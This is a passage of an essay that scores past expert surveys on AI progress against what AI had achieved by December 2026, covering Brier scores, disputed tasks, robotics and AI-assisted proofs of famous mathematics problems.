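Patrick Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the 32 task forecasts from the 2016 survey. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, since the earliest date in the other framing was 2026. He took the tasks that the median respondent had expected to be feasible within five and a half years and checked whether anyone had publicly achieved them within six and a half. He added the extra year because the definition of "feasible" allows a lab that long.

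He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The forecasts implied about 9.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the probability given to a task, and o is 1 if AI achieved it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their predicted waits had been multiplied by 1.5 (about 0.26) or divided by 1.5 (0.29).

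The forecasts were a modest success. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The researchers predicted the overall number about right but were not very good at predicting which tasks would come first. This is partly because Levermore rounded probabilities down. He counted a task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten as 10%.

Levermore's table does show some skill in the forecasts. AI had achieved four of the eight tasks to which the researchers gave at least even odds, but only six of the other 24. The four it had not achieved among those eight were StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and laundry. Five of the six it had achieved among the other 24 involved language or code. Levermore also concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and programming, and more slowly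 in games and robotics.

Several of his verdicts were close calls. According to a note on the LessWrong copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, he changed his mind about StarCraft and about explaining a program's moves in a game, which worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He also ruled that AI could not yet write a high-grade high school history essay, because he had found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. One commenter had a history teacher mark such an essay, and it got 5 out of 9. Reversing that verdict alone would worsen the score to about 0.24, barely better than answering 50% throughout.

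The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had been working on a similar project, replied to Levermore that the 2022 forecasts looked far worse. He made the case in *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), which counted nine of the 32 tasks as achieved, all earlier than the median 2022 respondent had expected. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so early.

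Some of the nine tasks had already been achieved when the survey went out. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected a win at the World Series of Poker in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that the survey would not ask about something already done. But Alexander's three judges also credited ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed, with five new tasks. Respondents had expected these to take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

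Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts disputed two of the nine. He argued that language models should not count for the sorting tasks, whose descriptions restrict what the system may be given. The other seven all came earlier than forecast.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a task of medium difficulty, regardless of when they were surveyed. "About six years" was a good answer in 2016 but a bad one in 2022. As evidence, he notes that the median task's expected date moved three years later in the six years between surveys. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

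The 2023 survey shows some signs of the same problem. Alexander's judges counted explaining a program's moves in a game as done in 2022, but the task is 28th in the order that Grace and colleagues published a year later. However, the task description asks for an explanation that feels complete to a layman, for any game that a machine plays well, so respondents may have applied a stricter standard than the judges.

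### Eleven tasks in December 2026

The table covers all seven tasks added in 2023 and four older ones. "Disputed" means that whether a task has been achieved depends on how one reads its description or the evidence.

| Task | 50% year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment website | 2028 or earlier | Achieved |
| Fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier | Achieved |
| Write a song fit for the US Top 40 | 2033 or earlier | Disputed |
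| Fold laundry | 2033 or earlier | Not shown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2033 or earlier | Achieved |
| Win a 5-kilometre race on two legs | 2033 or earlier | Achieved, judging by pace |
| Find and patch a security flaw | 2033 or earlier | Achieved |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 2035 | Disputed |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | Not shown |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 2042 | Disputed |
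| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Disputed, but very probably feasible |

The payment website is the easiest task to judge. Commercially available coding agents build such sites from a written specification, including the connection to a payment company.

Fine-tuning is nearly as clear a case, because any improvement on the chosen benchmark counts as success. PostTrainBench, a test released in December 2025, gives an AI agent a small open-source model, one graphics processor and ten hours to raise the model's score. The leading agents raised scores substantially, though not as far as the models' developers had.

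The security task was achieved several years earlier than forecast. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which the entrants' systems worked without human help. The systems found and patched flaws that the organisers had planted, as well as some genuine ones in widely used open-source software.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The best human entrant scored 90. According to Alexander's tables, the median forecast for this task was 2051 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey, so the 2022 respondents were nearly right.

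It is harder to tell whether the two research tasks have been achieved. In PaperBench, a 2025 test by OpenAI, agents had to replicate 20 conference papers from scratch, and the best agent earned 21% of the marks. Today's agents are several generations newer, so that result is little evidence of what is feasible now. Testing them against the survey's own standard, that of the reproducibility challenge, would settle whether they can do these tasks.

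As for original papers, the start-up Intology announced in 2025 that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped with figures and formatting. The phrase "without more input from humans" rules out such help if read literally, but a well-funded lab could very likely automate that work within a year. One accepted paper doesn't show that a system can do this for any question it is given, as the description seems to require.

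The song task is disputed for a different reason. It only requires a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, and nobody can measure that separately from marketing and luck. In November 2025 a track by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, but that chart is not the Top 40, and a few thousand sales can be enough to lead it.

### Physical tasks

AI has achieved one of the three physical tasks in the table, which is to outrun the fastest humans over 5 kilometres. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than any human has run the distance. The winning robot a year earlier had taken 2 hours and 40 minutes. At its half-marathon pace, the Honor robot would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, while the human record is over twelve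 and a half. It did not race the fastest runners over 5 kilometres, as the task requires, but its speed leaves little doubt that the task is feasible.

Robots can also fold laundry, but the task as described requires the speed and quality of a shop employee. In one of the better-documented demonstrations, a Dyna Robotics robot folded napkins for 24 hours in 2025 at about 60% of human speed, and napkins are easier to fold than shirts. Wiring a house is further off, since it involves drilling, pulling cable through walls and working in a building the robot has never seen.

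Running fast mainly requires strong motors and good balance, whereas laundry and wiring require hands that can work with soft or awkward materials. That may explain the difference better than a general lag in robotics. Labs can also run thousands of copies of a software agent at once, but each attempt at wiring a house uses up materials and time. The researchers foresaw part of this, placing wiring at least 12 years after the payment website. They did not foresee that finding and patching security flaws would come before laundry, which they had ranked nine places earlier.

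### The long-unsolved mathematics problem

AI may already have achieved the task that researchers expected it to achieve last. Two results from autumn 2026 come close, but the doubt about both is whether they meet the condition "without more input from humans".

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid initially at rest. The official statement of the problem allows such a force. The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks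 every step.

Besides handing over a list, the company's staff gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and some for a disproof. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

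On a literal reading, this fails the condition because people intervened several times after the opening instructions. Their decision to focus on one problem may have mattered a great deal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper describes the work as "the output of mathematicians and AI models working together".

But the survey asked about feasibility, and OpenAI very probably could have managed without those interventions if it had tried for a year. By OpenAI's account, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so people were mostly moving ideas between groups and deciding where to use computing power. Another agent could plausibly do both. Less efficient choices would have slowed the project, but it took less than a week.

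Another objection is that the agents relied on published work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had built singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. The outside force in that construction was not smooth enough to meet the prize conditions, and the agents overcame this obstacle. Relying on published work doesn't break the survey's condition, because every mathematician does it and the task description doesn't ask for a new method.

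The other objection is that the model may have drawn on unpublished human ideas. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved Millennium Prize problems. The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI, including OpenAI's models, to solve a version of the Euler problem. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had accessed this work. OpenAI denies it, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If the pair's ideas did reach the model that way, the result would be weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

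In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026), and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. This result is more famous, but it fits the survey's description less well. Alpöge, a professional mathematician, guided the approach until near the end, when "Claude far outpaced me" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It is unknown whether Claude would have found the right approach without him.

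The Riemann proof is still indirect evidence about the forecast. Models from two companies solved two such problems in eleven weeks, which makes it harder to dismiss the Navier–Stokes result as a lucky match between one problem and one method. The systems also had a list of problems to choose from.

A related task, expected in 2045, was to think up and prove theorems fit for top journals "routinely and autonomously". Quanta Magazine reports that language models had produced proofs across many areas of mathematics since the start of summer 2026, so the proving part looks close to met. In both famous cases, however, people had posed the question long before.

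### Were the 2023 forecasts too late?

The seven tasks added in 2023 are the fairest test of the forecasts, because the organisers chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out. On the constant-chance calculation, one or two should have been feasible by now. Three clearly are, which could be luck. Three more are disputed, and if they count, the total is six, which would be very unlikely had the forecasts been sound. The result therefore depends largely on how strictly one reads "without more input from humans". Since the survey asked only what a lab could do within a year, a fairly generous reading seems right, and on that reading the researchers' forecasts for these tasks were much too late.

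Later forecasters also expected the mathematics to take longer. In *Wave 2* (2025) of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, or about 6% a year. AI did so within a year of the survey's close. Most of the argument about human input doesn't apply here, because substantial assistance counts and even the guided Riemann proof would qualify.

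These experts probably did not err simply because they lacked forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions about AI and several kinds of global risk that had resolved by mid-2025.

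Forecasters have done better when they had a trend to extend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four of five AI benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a test of security skills, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Judging by the reasons some forecasters gave, they had relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Most of the 39 tasks had no such trend in 2023, so the survey's respondents often had only a sense of difficulty to rely on.
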